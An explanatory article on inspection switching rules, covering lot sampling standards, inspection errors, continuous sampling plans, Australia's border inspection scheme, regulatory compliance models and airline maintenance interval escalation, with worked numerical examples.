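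| N (500), three times the AQL | 13.3% | 8.1% | 13.3% |

Neither proposal helped good producers much. For producers exactly at the 0.4% AQL, changing the rules raised acceptance by about two percentage points at most, whatever the sample size. Increasing the sample from 125 to 500 raised it by 11 or 12 points. For producers at three times the AQL, the larger sample also led to more bad lots being rejected under all three sets of rules. A buyer worried about unfair rejections would do better to take larger samples, if it can afford them, than to change the switching rules.

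The Japanese rules gave clearly better protection against bad lots, but they required a second table of limit numbers and more record-keeping, in a scheme that users already found hard to administer. When Brown and Rutemiller left out reduced inspection, the Japanese rules also accepted fewer good lots than the military rules at every AQL they tried, which was the opposite of what the manufacturers wanted.

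Brown and Rutemiller's proposal barely reduced protection with a sample of 125, but with a sample of 500 it accepted many more lots at twice the AQL than the military rules did. The acceptance rate also doesn't measure all of the lost protection. Without the limit number, many more suppliers that only just meet the standard would qualify for smaller samples, and the buyer would take longer to notice if their quality fell.

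### How long a fall in quality goes unnoticed

Long-run acceptance rates hold only if quality never changes, but buyers inspect mainly because it might change. *A renewal look at switching rules in the MIL-STD-105D sampling system* (Yang, 1990) derives a formula for a limited number of lots, which is closer to a real contract. A buyer who has relaxed inspection needs a simpler figure, the number of lots that will arrive before inspection becomes stricter again.

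Suppose the seal supplier is on reduced inspection, with samples of 50 and up to 2 bad seals allowed, when a worn mould raises the share of bad seals to 3%. Each lot now has a 19% chance of failing. With a chance of failure f, the first failure comes after 1/f lots on average, so normal inspection resumes after about five lots, of which the pump maker accepts about four. If the share rises only to 2%, each lot has an 8% chance of failing, and normal inspection resumes after about 13 lots, of which the pump maker accepts about 12.

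These are averages, and the wait varies widely. At 3% bad, the first 11 lots have a one-in-ten chance of all passing. At 2%, the first 28 lots, more than half a year of weekly deliveries, have the same chance.

The inspector will usually have seen signs of trouble by the time the switch happens. *On the relation between the distributions of stopping time and stopped sum* studies both how long the switch takes and how many bad items are found in the meantime.

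The 2010 paper uses a simpler rule that requires several consecutive lots to fail, but the same two quantities matter for the seals. At 2% bad, the inspector finds one bad seal per sample on average, so by the time a lot fails, the samples have contained about 13 bad seals in 640. A process at the AQL would produce that many bad seals less than 2% of the time. The scheme doesn't respond earlier because it never adds the samples together. It returns to normal inspection only when a single sample contains three bad seals.

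The 1963 rules were much quicker here, because inspection returned to normal as soon as a reduced sample contained 2 bad seals, even if the lot passed. With that trigger, the return would take a little over two lots at 3% bad and about four at 2%. ISO removed the trigger, which made the return roughly two to three times slower for bad suppliers but reduced false alarms. A supplier at half the AQL would lose reduced inspection about once every 490 lots under ISO's rule, compared with once every 38 under the 1963 rules.

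Returning to normal inspection doesn't stop the bad lots either. The next table follows the supplier through ISO's whole sequence until sampling stops, assuming quality falls suddenly and the supplier does nothing about it. Each lot contains 2,000 seals.

| New share nonconforming | Lots on reduced | Lots on normal | Lots on tightened | Lots accepted in total | Bad seals in accepted lots |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
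| 2% | 13 | 13 | 12 | 28 | about 1,130 |
| 3% | 5 | 4 | 7 | 8 | about 480 |
| 5% | 2 | 2 | 5 | 2 | about 170 |

The smallest fall in quality lets through the most bad seals, because the scheme takes so long to react to it. When 3% of the seals are bad, about half of the accepted lots get through during reduced inspection. If the supplier had been on normal inspection when the mould wore out, the pump maker would have accepted about four bad lots instead of eight.

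### When the inspector makes mistakes

All these figures assume that the inspector classifies every seal correctly. Khan and Duffuaa (2002), in *Effect of Inspection Errors on the Performance of Inspection Plans*, consider two kinds of mistake. The inspector may call a good item bad, with probability e1 (the false-alarm rate), or call a bad item good, with probability e2 (the miss rate). If the true share of bad items is p, the share that the inspector reports is on average

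p × (1 − e2) + (1 − p) × e1

The first term represents the bad items the inspector catches, and the second represents the good items the inspector wrongly rejects. Khan and Duffuaa applied the formula to single plans without switching and found that missed defects raise the share of bad items reaching the customer at every level of incoming quality. They warn that customers may believe quality is acceptable when it is not.

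Switching makes the problem worse, because the inspector's results also determine how much inspection follows. The table applies the formula to the seals under ISO's rules.

| True share nonconforming | Inspector | Reported share | Chance that a ten-lot run earns 30 points | Average wait for a failed lot on reduced inspection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | Makes no mistakes | 2% | 0.2% | 13 lots |
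| 2% | Misses half the bad seals | 1% | 25% | 72 lots |
| 2% | Misses three-quarters | 0.5% | 77% | 490 lots |
| 0.5% | Makes no mistakes | 0.5% | 77% | 490 lots |
| 0.5% | Condemns 1% of good seals | 1.5% | 3% | 26 lots |

With a careful inspector, a supplier at twice the AQL has almost no chance of earning reduced inspection in a given run of ten lots. An inspector who misses half the bad seals raises that chance to one in four. The same inspector then takes the smaller samples, so the return to normal inspection takes 72 lots instead of 13. If the inspector misses three-quarters of the bad seals, the supplier's record looks the same as that of a supplier with a quarter as many.

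False alarms have a large effect even when they are rare, because nearly all the seals are good. A false-alarm rate of 1% triples the reported share of bad seals for an excellent supplier, from 0.5% to 1.5%. Under the 1963 rules, a supplier that appeared to have 1.5% bad seals would reach a stop after 67 lots on average. But false alarms are easier to correct than missed defects, because the supplier can ask for the rejected seal back and measure it again, whereas a bad seal that the inspector missed goes into a pump. Complaints from suppliers will therefore tend to make inspectors more lenient, and there may be no comparable pressure to make them more careful.

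The 2026 edition from ISO has a clause headed "Inspection Errors" that ISO (1999) lacked. Khan and Duffuaa recommend measuring the errors in designed experiments, training inspectors whose error rates are too high, and choosing plans that allow for the errors that remain. If an inspector missed half the bad seals and raised no false alarms, a sample of 250 would give about the same protection as a perfect inspection of 125 with the same acceptance number.

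If the buyer knows both error rates, it can also estimate the true share by subtracting e1 from the reported share and dividing the result by 1 − e1 − e2. It has to measure the two rates separately because the two kinds of error can cancel out in the reported share. An inspector who misses half the bad seals and rejects 1% of the good ones will report 1.98% when the true share is 2%, even though about half of the rejected seals are good.

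## Continuous sampling, from factory lines to border inspection

The sampling standards judge goods lot by lot, but items on a conveyor belt come past one at a time, with no natural batches. In 1943 Harold Dodge of Bell Labs published a switching rule for such lines, now known as CSP-1, the first continuous sampling plan. As Hryniewicz (2011), in *Acceptance Sampling of Discrete Continuous Processes*, sets it out, the plan has two steps:

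1. Inspect every item until i consecutive items are good.
2. Then inspect only a random fraction f of the items. As soon as one of them is bad, go back to step 1.

Suppose a factory that makes light switches chooses i = 100 and f = 1/10. The inspector tests every switch until 100 in a row work, then tests about one in ten. Skip-lot inspection applies the same idea to whole lots. Hryniewicz allows the inspector to take every tenth item instead of sampling at random. This is risky if the line has ten moulds and one is cracked, because every sampled switch, or none of them, might come from the cracked mould.

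A run of 100 good switches is weak evidence of a line's quality. By the rule of three, it shows with 95% confidence only that no more than about 3% are bad, and a line with 2% bad switches has a 13% chance of producing 100 good ones in a row. CSP-1 can relax inspection on so little evidence because full inspection resumes as soon as an inspector finds one bad switch.

### The share inspected and the share passed on

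Let p be the chance that a switch is bad and q = 1 − p the chance that it is good. Full inspection lasts for an average of

u = (1 − q^i) / (p × q^i)

switches, because the inspector has to restart the count after every bad one. Once sampling begins, the inspector needs 1/p tests on average to find a bad switch, and makes one test for every 1/f switches, so sampling lasts for an average of

v = 1 / (f × p)

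switches. Over a whole cycle the line makes u + v switches and the inspector tests u + f × v of them. Dividing the second figure by the first gives the average fraction inspected:

F = f / (f + (1 − f) × q^i)

If the factory replaces every bad switch the inspector finds, bad switches reach customers only from the untested share, so the outgoing share of bad switches is p × (1 − F).

| True share bad | Average length of full inspection | Average length of sampling | Share inspected | Bad share passed on |
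|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 130 switches | 2,000 switches | 16% | 0.4% |
| 1% | 173 switches | 1,000 switches | 23% | 0.8% |
| 2% | 327 switches | 500 switches | 46% | 1.1% |
| 5% | 3,358 switches | 200 switches | 95% | 0.25% |

Customers get more bad switches from a line with 2% bad than from one with 5% bad. In each spell of sampling, the inspector's one-in-ten sample misses nine bad switches on average before catching one, whatever the line's quality. This happens once per cycle, so quality matters because it changes the cycle's length. A cycle takes 1,173 switches at 1% bad, mostly because bad ones are slow to turn up in the sample, and 3,558 at 5% bad, mostly because the line takes a long time to produce 100 good ones in a row. The cycle is shortest in between, and the share of bad switches reaching customers peaks at 1.09% when about 2.1% of the line's switches are bad.

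Dodge called this peak the average outgoing quality limit. It describes what customers receive, whereas the AQL describes what a producer submits. The factory can calculate the limit without knowing how good the line is. Different plans can have the same limit. If the factory tested one switch in 20 instead of one in ten, it could keep the limit at 1.09% by requiring a run of about 140 good switches. But then 19 bad switches, instead of nine, would get through in each spell of sampling, so customers would be worse off after a sudden fall in quality.

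For this reason Dodge set a second requirement, on how quickly the inspector notices such a fall. As with the insurance letters, if the share of bad switches jumps to 5% during one-in-ten sampling, the jump goes unnoticed for 200 switches on average, with a one-in-ten chance of more than 459. A factory that finds this too slow has to raise f, since requiring a longer run of good switches before sampling starts doesn't speed up detection afterwards.

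The limit also depends on the inspector catching every bad switch tested. Suppose the inspector misses half of them. If 5% of incoming switches are bad, the inspector finds 2.5%, so tests 58% of the switches instead of 95% and lets through 3.5% instead of 0.25%. If 10% are bad, 5.3% get through. The share of bad switches getting through no longer peaks and then falls as incoming quality worsens, because even full inspection misses half of them.

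### When quality does not hold steady

Like the rule of three, Dodge's formulas assume independent items and a constant chance of a defect, a condition that Derman, Johns and Lieberman, in *Continuous Sampling Procedures Without Control*, call statistical control. In 1945 Abraham Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz pointed out that CSP-1 doesn't keep to its limit if quality varies. Lieberman (1953), in *A Note on Dodge's Continuous Inspection Plan*, proved that the plan still has a limit in that case, but a different one. Hryniewicz gives it as

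(1/f − 1) / (i + 1/f)

For the switches this is 9/110, or 8.2%, more than seven times the ordinary limit. To reach it, the line would have to make only good switches during full inspection and only bad ones during sampling. The cycle would then shrink to 110 switches, 100 good and ten bad, and the inspector would catch one of the ten. A 1965 paper by White showed that an "evil demon" who knew the inspector's every move could arrange this. Critics of the figure call these conditions unrealistic, which is true for a machine because it can't know when the inspector is sampling, but a supplier often can.

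### Softer returns and lower fractions

On a good line, the return to full inspection is often a false alarm. If one switch in 1,000 is bad, CSP-1 requires a return to full inspection about every 10,000 switches. Hryniewicz regards these frequent changes as the plan's weakest point because they are hard to organise. In 1951 Dodge and Mary Torrey published two variants that allow sampling to continue after an isolated bad item.

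Under CSP-2, the inspector keeps sampling after a bad item and returns to full inspection only if another turns up among the next k sampled items. With k = 100, the same excellent line would return to full inspection about once every 115,000 switches. In exchange, the worst-case share of bad items in the outgoing product rises from 1.09% to about 1.45%. CSP-2 therefore needs a longer initial run to reach the same limit as CSP-1, according to the North American Plant Protection Organization (NAPPO) manual *Risk Based Sampling*.

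CSP-2 also reacts more slowly when a machine breaks, because the inspector waits for a second bad item in the sample. CSP-3 adds a quick check. After a bad item, the inspector tests the next four items in a row, returns to full inspection if any of them is bad, and otherwise continues as in CSP-2. If half the switches have suddenly become bad, the inspector will find a bad one among the four 94% of the time, but only 19% of the time if the share of bad switches has risen to 5%, so CSP-3 protects mainly against severe drops in quality.

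The multi-level plans that Gerald Lieberman and Herbert Solomon published in 1955 changed how far inspection can fall. The inspector lowers the fraction of items inspected in steps, for example to a half, a quarter and an eighth, after a run of good items at each level. A bad item raises the fraction by only one step. With runs of 100, a line with no defects reaches one in eight after 700 items: 100 under full inspection, 200 at one in two and 400 at one in four. Each further step would take twice as long as the one before, because the inspector checks items half as often.

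Returning to full inspection is also slow. If the share of bad switches rises to 5% while the inspector is testing one in eight, full inspection resumes after about 280 switches on average, because the inspector has to find a bad one at each of the three levels. About 11 bad switches get through by then. In 1957, Derman and two co-authors proposed a tightened version in which any bad item restores full inspection at once. With the same fractions, that version would take 160 switches on average and let seven bad ones through. It lets a factory lower inspection gradually and restore it in one step, but the factory will have more false alarms.

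Later plans use more of the record. One by Belyaev lengthens the required run of good items each time the inspector finds a bad one during full inspection. With i = 100, a line with 1% or more bad items eventually stays on full inspection permanently. Bourke's plans keep a running score based on the gaps between bad items. For the same outgoing limit, they switch between full inspection and sampling much less often than CSP-1 or CSP-2.

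### Australia's border inspections

Australia once inspected every consignment of imported plant products for pests, diseased material and other biosecurity risks. *When does poor governance presage biosecurity risk?* (Lane, Arthur and colleagues, 2017) reports that over four years inspectors found risk material in 59 of 4,623 consignments of cashew nuts, or one in 78, and that this material was of very low severity. By contrast, more than half of all kiwi fruit consignments failed inspection. In 2008, a government review recommended basing inspection on risk because it considered zero risk neither attainable nor desirable.

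Since 2013 the agriculture department has used continuous sampling for selected low-risk goods. The Department of Agriculture's *Compliance-Based Intervention Scheme (CBIS)* lists the eligible products, which include dried fruit, spices, raw nuts, and some fresh produce from named countries, such as avocados from New Zealand and table grapes from the United States. It also covers some animal products, among them certain prawns and hides, and for some medicines and for tea bags it relaxes the checking of documents instead of inspections. In August 2026 the department added three more products, according to DAFF's *New plant commodities incorporated onto the Compliance-Based Intervention Scheme (CBIS)* (2026): treated whole garlic, ready-to-eat pomegranate seeds from India, and bulgur wheat. (DAFF is the department's current abbreviation.)

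The department first inspects every consignment from an importer. After a set number of consecutive passes, which it calls the "census number", it inspects only a fraction of consignments, the "monitoring fraction". It sets both figures for each product according to biosecurity risk and reviews them regularly. The scheme's public page doesn't list them, but NAPPO puts the reduced rates at between 10% and 50%.

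The fraction applies to each line (a separately declared product) of a consignment, and software selects the lines at random. At 20%, the chance that inspectors examine at least one line is 20% for a consignment with one eligible line and 67% for a consignment with five.

After a failure, the importer goes back to 100% inspection and has to earn the reduced rate again. Lane and colleagues describe the department's method as CSP-3, but the public rule makes no allowance for a first failure, so for an importer it works like CSP-1. Under a DAFF notice, any failure at inspection counts, even the presence of by-catch. However, the software raises the rate only if an officer records the failure against the line the software had selected, so the return to 100% inspection depends on correct data entry as well as on what the inspector sees.

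A second safeguard applies to the whole product. In a notice about document checks, DAFF reserves the right to change the checking rate if biosecurity risks change or the scheme does not work as expected. A new pest in an exporting country could make every importer's record out of date before any of them fails an inspection.

### What the evaluations found

The Centre of Excellence for Biosecurity Risk Analysis (CEBRA), based at the University of Melbourne, developed and tested the sampling plans with the department. In evaluations cited by Lane and colleagues, CSP-3 had less leakage (risk material that inspection misses) than random sampling and needed fewer inspections for each detection.

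A continuous plan can beat random selection only if failures cluster, so that an importer who has just failed is more likely than others to fail again. If every cashew consignment had the same 1.3% chance of failing, independently of the others, past results would not help inspectors choose which consignments to open, and they would need about 78 inspections per detection under any rule.

Suppose nine in ten consignments come from careful importers with a 0.3% failure rate and the rest from careless ones with a 10% failure rate, so the overall rate is close to the cashew average. The department applies CSP-1 to each importer separately, with a census number of 10 and a fraction of 20%. It inspects about 20% of the careful importers' consignments and 42% of the careless ones'. Overall, it inspects 23% of consignments but catches 37% of the contaminated ones, making about 48 inspections per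 detection.

Even in this favourable example, 63% of the contaminated consignments get through, whereas full inspection by a perfect inspector would stop them all. A plan can therefore beat random sampling and still increase leakage. NAPPO warns that leakage will probably rise if an agency only cuts inspections of low-risk goods. To lower leakage, importers have to respond to the incentive by sending cleaner goods and, in NAPPO's view, the agency also has to move inspectors to riskier goods.

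There is good evidence that past failures predict later ones. Lane and colleagues analysed about 48,300 inspections of imported fruit from 2007 to 2011, of which about 5,300 found a regulated pest, the kind the department most wants to keep out. They ranked imports by one year's rate of such finds and tested the ranking on the next year's inspections. Given one consignment with a regulated pest and one without, the ranking put the infested one higher 90% to 94% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

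A ranking based only on paperwork failures still scored 74% to 82%. Minor faults are much more common than serious ones in many records, so they can give an earlier sign of carelessness. But part of the ranking's success comes from differences between products, since any ranking that places kiwi fruit above a low-risk fruit will do well. When Lane and colleagues compared suppliers of the same product, the results varied widely. They also assumed that border inspections had found all significant contamination.

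The savings are easier to measure. *Australian Experience RBS* (Ransom 2017), a presentation by a department official, reports 11,608 fewer inspections of low-risk plant products in 2017, which saved importers A$1.05 million, or about A$90 per inspection. CEBRA's *Inspection efficiency* quotes another official, who puts the total savings since 2013 at A$1.8 million and says the change brought no reduction in assurance. These figures do not show whether the goods have become cleaner.

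Other countries report savings too. NAPPO cites an analysis of CSP-3 for low-risk importers in Mexico in 2013, which found that the plan would cut inspection costs by about half. In the United States, Caton, a pest analyst at the Department of Agriculture, reported that a trial of risk-based sampling saved 50% to 70% of inspection time for most goods and regions, and that leakage "did not greatly increase".

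CEBRA also studied whether the rules change what importers do. In a laboratory experiment, participants' choice of supplier depended on how much they knew about the inspection rules and whether they received feedback on their performance. An importer who doesn't know that clean consignments lead to fewer inspections has no reason to pay more for a cleaner supplier. The department responded to the findings by sending importers written reports on their compliance.

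### Firms that respond to the rule

Economists had already studied this kind of incentive. US environmental regulators rarely punished violations, and expected fines were small compared with the cost of compliance, yet firms complied much of the time. In 1988 the economist Winston Harrington proposed a switching model to explain this. Cason and Gangadharan (2006) describe the model and test it on students in *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement*.

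The regulator divides firms into two groups. Firms in the lenient group face few inspections and small fines, and firms in the strict group face more inspections and larger fines. A firm caught violating in the lenient group moves to the strict one. A firm that passes an inspection in the strict group returns to the lenient group with some probability.

In one of the experiment's settings, compliance costs 200 units per round. The lenient group has a 20% chance of inspection and a fine of 50, and the strict group has a 50% chance and a fine of 300. A violation in the strict group therefore costs 150 on average, less than compliance. If the rounds were independent, a firm interested only in money would never comply.

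But a firm that complies in the strict group has a 50% chance of being inspected and, if inspected, a 90% chance of release. Each round of compliance thus gives it a 45% chance of returning to the lenient group, where a violation costs only 10 units on average. In the experiment, each round had a 90% chance of being followed by another. A firm in the strict group that keeps violating can expect to pay about 1,500 units over the remaining rounds, compared with about 880 if it complies until its release and then violates again. Harrington's model therefore predicts compliance in the strict group even though the fine alone does not justify it.

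In the long run, such a firm spends 69% of its time in the lenient group, violating, and 31% in the strict group, complying. The regulator inspects it in about 29% of rounds. If the regulator instead inspected at a constant 29% rate, a violation would cost only 88 on average, even with the higher fine, and the firm would never comply. Switching thus achieves some compliance with a small inspection budget. However, firms comply only while under strict inspection, so those with the better current status are the ones violating.

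The 114 students behaved roughly as the model predicts, though less consistently. In this setting, they violated 89% of the time in the lenient group and 37% of the time in the strict group. Firms have less reason to comply when the strict group is hard to leave. When the chance of release after a compliant inspection was only 10%, violations in the strict group rose to 49%, compared with the model's prediction of 100%.

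Field evidence is thinner because nobody knows what uninspected firms did. Cason and Gangadharan cite two studies. Helland found that US pulp and paper mills were inspected more often for one or two quarters after a violation, and Eckert found that inspections of Canadian petroleum storage sites deterred later violations, but only slightly. *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted* (Raymond, 1999) showed that Harrington's result may not hold if the regulator doesn't know each firm's compliance costs. *Regulatory dealing* offers a rival explanation for the high compliance, in which the regulator tolerates violations in some contexts to get more compliance in others.

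### Exploiting a predictable relaxation

A cheating importer can come close to matching White's demon without special knowledge, because it can count its own passes and see when inspections become rare. Suppose again a census number of 10 and a fraction of 20%. The importer sends ten clean consignments, then switches to a cheap supplier whose goods are always contaminated. On average, inspectors catch the fifth contaminated consignment, and the importer goes back to clean goods for the next ten. An average of four in every 15 consignments, or 27%, are therefore contaminated and get through. If every consignment had the same chance of contamination, that share could not exceed 6.6%, however high the chance.

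It is unclear how many importers could do this. Insects get into clean cargo, and importers can't control contamination exactly. But they can choose a cheaper supplier or skip a cleaning step, and the scheme's reward for good behaviour is modest. At a 20% inspection rate, a compliant importer avoids four inspections in five. If each inspection costs A$90, that saves about A$72 per line on average, and the importer also avoids the delays.

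The department could make the strategy less profitable by setting the census number at 50, so that only 7% of the cheating importer's consignments would get through contaminated. Inspecting half the consignments after ten passes would hold that figure to 8%, but careful importers would face far more inspections. A penalty for each failure would also help, since the importer in the example fails once in every cycle. Hiding the rule would make cheating harder, but it would also remove the incentive that CEBRA found in its experiment. It seems better to publish the rule and keep only the random selection secret.

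The record also has to belong to whoever controls quality, because otherwise a poor supplier could sell through an importer with a good record and benefit from the lower inspection rate. The department uses supplier codes for New Zealand avocados and has moved US cherries and stone fruit to a supplier-based model.

Tax experiments suggest another defence, which is to check earlier items after finding a violation. Cason and Gangadharan describe a 1993 study by Alm and colleagues in which a discovered violation led to audits of later years under one rule and earlier years under another. Under the first rule, people could cheat until an audit caught them and then report honestly until the extra audits ended. The second produced more compliance, because people couldn't go back and correct what they had already filed. Border inspectors can't check cashews that have already been eaten, but the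 second rule can be used wherever the unchecked items still exist.

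## How airlines earn longer maintenance intervals

Airlines decide how long an aircraft may fly before mechanics check each part of it again. This interval is measured in flight hours, flights or calendar time, and lengthening it is called interval escalation. A clean record is harder to use here than in sampling because an aircraft part keeps ageing, whereas a supplier's next lot usually comes from the same process as the last one. A part that was always sound at 5,000 hours may not be sound at 8,000.

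### Fixed overhauls and the six failure patterns

Airlines used to remove most complex parts at a fixed age and overhaul them, because they believed every part became unreliable beyond a certain age. *Reliability-Centered Maintenance* (Nowlan and Heap, 1978) describes how evidence undermined that belief. By the late 1950s, the US aviation regulator had found engines whose failure rate it could not control by any feasible change to the content or frequency of overhauls. In 1960 it formed a task force with the airlines to find out why.

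Nowlan and Heap worked for United Airlines and wrote their report for the US Defense Department. For each type of component, they plotted the chance that a part which had survived to a given age would fail in the next short period. The curves fell into six patterns.

| Pattern | Chance of failure as the part ages | Share of component types |
|---|---|---|
| A | High when new, then steady, then rising sharply | 4% |
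| B | Steady or slowly rising, then rising sharply | 2% |
| C | Rising gradually, with no distinct wear-out age | 5% |
| D | Low when new, rising quickly to a steady level | 7% |
| E | Steady at every age | 14% |
| F | High when new, then steady or rising very slowly | 68% |

Only 6% of the component types had a distinct wear-out age. Nowlan and Heap thought an age limit might also help with types that followed pattern C. The remaining 89% gained nothing from overhaul at a fixed age.

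For pattern F, an overhaul can do harm. Suppose a pump normally fails once per 10,000 hours, but three times as often in the first 200 hours after installation. Each overhaul restarts those 200 hours and adds 0.04 failures on average, so 25 unnecessary overhauls cause an average of one extra failure.

The shares are of component types, not failures or accidents, and some important parts, such as tyres and brakes, do wear out. A flat curve also covers only the ages that parts reached. But the main finding was not limited to one airline. *U.S. Navy Analysis of Submarine Maintenance Data*, from SUBMEPP, the organisation that plans maintenance for US submarines, reports that in most cases overhaul time had no relationship with submarine reliability either.

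Airlines acted on the finding by scheduling fewer items for overhaul. The first maintenance programme for the Douglas DC-8, designed in the 1950s, scheduled 339 items, according to Nowlan and Heap, while the programme for the later DC-10 scheduled seven.

### Age exploration

Without fixed overhauls, airlines rely more on inspections that look for early signs of failure, such as a small crack or metal particles in the oil. The interval has to be shorter than the time between the first detectable sign and the failure. Suppose a crack becomes visible 3,000 hours before it is dangerous. Inspections every 1,500 hours give mechanics two chances to see it. If they inspect every 4,000 hours, one crack in four will grow from invisible to dangerous between inspections. A fleet with no cracks yet will have a clean record at either interval, so a long clean record does not justify going beyond 3,000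 hours.

Nobody knows these times well when an aircraft is new. Nowlan and Heap's answer is age exploration, which means learning from parts in service how they deteriorate with age. The airline starts with a cautious interval and examines a few of the units with the most hours. If their condition is good, it lengthens the interval a little, lets the oldest units reach the new limit, and examines them again. It stops lengthening the interval when their condition no longer supports an extension.

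Suppose a hinge bearing is safe until it has lost 1 mm to wear. At 3,000 hours, mechanics measure the five oldest bearings and find that the worst has lost 0.25 mm. If wear is steady, it should lose about 0.38 mm by 4,500 hours, so the airline extends the inspection interval to 4,500 hours. At that point the worst bearing has lost 0.6 mm, which is still within the limit. But wear is speeding up, so the airline has good reason not to extend the interval again.

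If the first five measurements had been recorded only as passes, they would have been almost useless, because up to 45% of such bearings could still be bad, by the same arithmetic as the rule of three. The measurements support a decision because they show how far each bearing is from the limit. This works only for parts that deteriorate gradually, since mechanics have nothing to measure in a circuit that works perfectly until it fails.

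The savings can be large. According to Nowlan and Heap, United spent 66,000 labour hours on major structural inspections of the Boeing 747 before reaching an interval of 20,000 flight hours for the first heavy inspections. Under the older policies, reaching the same interval for the smaller DC-8 had taken more than 4 million labour hours.

### MSG-3 and the maintenance review board

A new type of aircraft needs a maintenance schedule before it has any service record. Manufacturers and airlines now write one using a method called MSG-3, named after the third task force of the industry's Maintenance Steering Group. For each important system, they list what it has to do, how it could fail, what would cause the failure and what its effects would be. They then ask whether the crew would notice the failure during normal duties and whether it could endanger the aircraft.

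The answers put each failure into a numbered category. Failures that the crew would notice are in category 5 if they affect safety, 6 if they disrupt operations and 7 if they only cost money. Hidden failures, which nobody notices until the failed function is needed, are in category 8 if they could endanger safety in combination with another failure, and in category 9 otherwise. The engineers then choose a task, such as lubrication, an inspection or replacement at a set age. If no task is effective against a failure in category 5 or 8, the manufacturer has to redesign the system.

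In the United States, a maintenance review board run by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) oversees an aircraft type's first maintenance schedule. In a circular from the 1970s, the FAA left it to a committee of airlines and the manufacturer to submit proposed schedule changes to the board once the type had been in service. Manufacturers still revise their schedules using experience from the world fleet, which is especially useful for rare failures. If a part fails once per million flight hours, an airline that flies 200,000 hours a year will see about one failure every five years, while a world fleet that flies 10 million hours a year will have about ten a year.

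An airline may use these revisions to adjust its own schedule. But the FAA's *Reliability Program Methods* (2018), the agency's main guidance on changing intervals, forbids airlines from picking only the favourable ones. If the manufacturer lengthens 30 intervals and shortens 10, the airline can't treat the 30 as evidence and ignore the 10. It has to evaluate every revision by the same written criteria.

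How an airline responds to a revision depends on its own reliability record. If its reliability is acceptable, it may adopt or decline the revision, whether it relaxes or tightens maintenance. If its reliability is poor, it should not lengthen the interval until it has dealt with the problem, and it should accept a shorter interval or an added task unless it has developed its own remedy. It keeps declined revisions on file in case trouble appears later.

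### Changing an interval without prior approval

A US airline can ask the FAA to accept either its maintenance intervals or its method for setting them, called a reliability programme. *Reliability Program Methods* (AC 120-17B) describes one acceptable design, but airlines may use another that the FAA accepts. It replaced a 1978 circular, which the FAA had asked an advisory committee to review after a 2009 recommendation from US accident investigators. The FAA last updated the guidance in July 2026.

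The airline submits its programme to the local FAA office, where an inspector authorises it if it is acceptable. The airline can then add or delete most tasks, or lengthen or shorten their intervals, without prior approval. The FAA may evaluate any change afterwards and can check whether the airline followed its own process. The FAA must still approve some extensions of engines' time in service, and it bases that approval on demonstrated reliability, a proper justification and a risk analysis.

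In a reliability programme, an airline collects data on failures, delays, unplanned removals of parts and findings at scheduled checks. It compares the data with performance standards and investigates results outside normal variation. Suppose mechanics across a fleet have to remove an average of four valves of one type a month. If removals vary at random, the standard deviation is two, and the airline might set an alert for any month with more than eight. If the removal rate stayed the same, there would be a false alert about once every four years. If the rate doubled, the alert would come after about two and a half months on average. An airline that monitors 200 such parts would have about four false alerts a month. The FAA warns against setting alert levels too low as well as too high. It also wants airlines to investigate events that affect safety, however few there are.

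Some tasks are outside this freedom:

- tasks required by airworthiness directives, the FAA's orders to correct unsafe conditions;
- airworthiness limitations, which include mandatory replacement times and inspection intervals;
- certification maintenance requirements, and the maximum intervals of tasks that made such a requirement unnecessary;
- fuel tank safety tasks and critical limits on the design configuration;
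- structural sampling periods set by the maintenance review board.

An airline also can't use its programme to delete a task in category 5 or 8, although it may be able to change the interval.

An airline's own record could rarely justify changing maintenance tasks that guard against catastrophic failures. US certification standards aim to limit catastrophic failures of a system to at most about one per billion flight hours. By the rule of three, an airline would need 3 billion flight hours without such a failure to confirm that rate.

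The 2026 update is labelled editorial, but it makes one substantive change for electrical wiring. The original appendix (FAA, 2018) required approval to delete a wiring task. The current appendix also requires an FAA inspector to approve changes to the interval, and the FAA's certification office to approve deletions and other changes to the task.

Airlines can have separate authority to extend intervals temporarily, for example when an aircraft cannot reach a hangar in time. An FAA notice (2020) allows this short-term escalation for whole checks or single tasks, but tasks linked to certification requirements must still stay within the limits that certification would impose.

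### Why an early check cannot support a longer interval

Airlines often do a task early because the aircraft is already in the hangar for other work. The FAA therefore uses task yield, which is the actual interval divided by the interval the schedule allows. In its example, mechanics did a 7,500-hour task at 7,100 hours, for a yield of 94.7%. The checks that an airline uses to evaluate an interval should have an average yield of at least 90%, and none should be below 80%.

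Suppose an airline has five clean results for this task, with yields of 100%, 98%, 95%, 85% and 72%. The average is exactly 90%, but the check at 72% can't be used because it took place at only 5,400 hours. If the part starts to corrode at about 6,000 hours, that check would have been clean however fast the corrosion spread afterwards. A hundred more checks at 5,400 hours would add no evidence about how fast it spreads.

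The FAA treats early defects differently from early clean results. If mechanics find serious corrosion at 5,400 hours, the airline should include it in the analysis, because serious corrosion at 72% of the interval suggests that the interval is too long. An early defect is much stronger evidence than an early clean result, so a fair count should give it more weight. The FAA makes an exception for properly applied Weibull analysis, a statistical method that estimates how the chance of failure changes with age. This method can use a part that was sound at 5,400 hours as evidence about the first 5,400 hours only.

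The FAA measures yield against the current interval, so even a perfect yield doesn't cover all of a longer one. If the airline wants to go from 7,500 to 10,000 hours, a clean check at exactly 7,500 covers only 75% of the proposed interval. If yield were measured against the proposed interval, checks done exactly on time would fall below the 80% minimum for any extension of more than a quarter. The airline needs other evidence about the hours that no part has yet flown between checks.

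### Evidence for different kinds of task

The kind of evidence that can justify a change depends on how a failure would be discovered. The FAA recommends roughly the following.

| Task | Main evidence | Supporting evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Systems and engines, failures the crew would notice | Trouble in service | Findings at the scheduled task |
| Structure, general areas of the aircraft, wiring | Findings at the scheduled task | Trouble in service |
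| Hidden failures | Findings at the scheduled task, or sampling at the proposed interval | In category 8 only: failure data from the MSG analysis, a larger data set or earlier performances of the task |
| Lubrication | Amount of lubricant used, sampling at the proposed interval, or wear found when mechanics take parts apart | Reliability in service |
| Filters | Remaining life at the current interval, or sampling at the proposed interval | Reliability in service, if anyone would notice the failure |

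Before an airline extends lubrication from 1,000 to 1,500 hours for the whole fleet, it can let a few aircraft reach 1,500 hours and check the grease and the wear. This sampling is a small-scale form of age exploration. Reliability in service is only supporting evidence because a dry joint can work for a long time while it wears. Before Flight 261 crashed, Alaska Airlines had lengthened the lubrication and inspection intervals for a jackscrew, the screw that moves the horizontal tail, without adequate evidence from such sampling.

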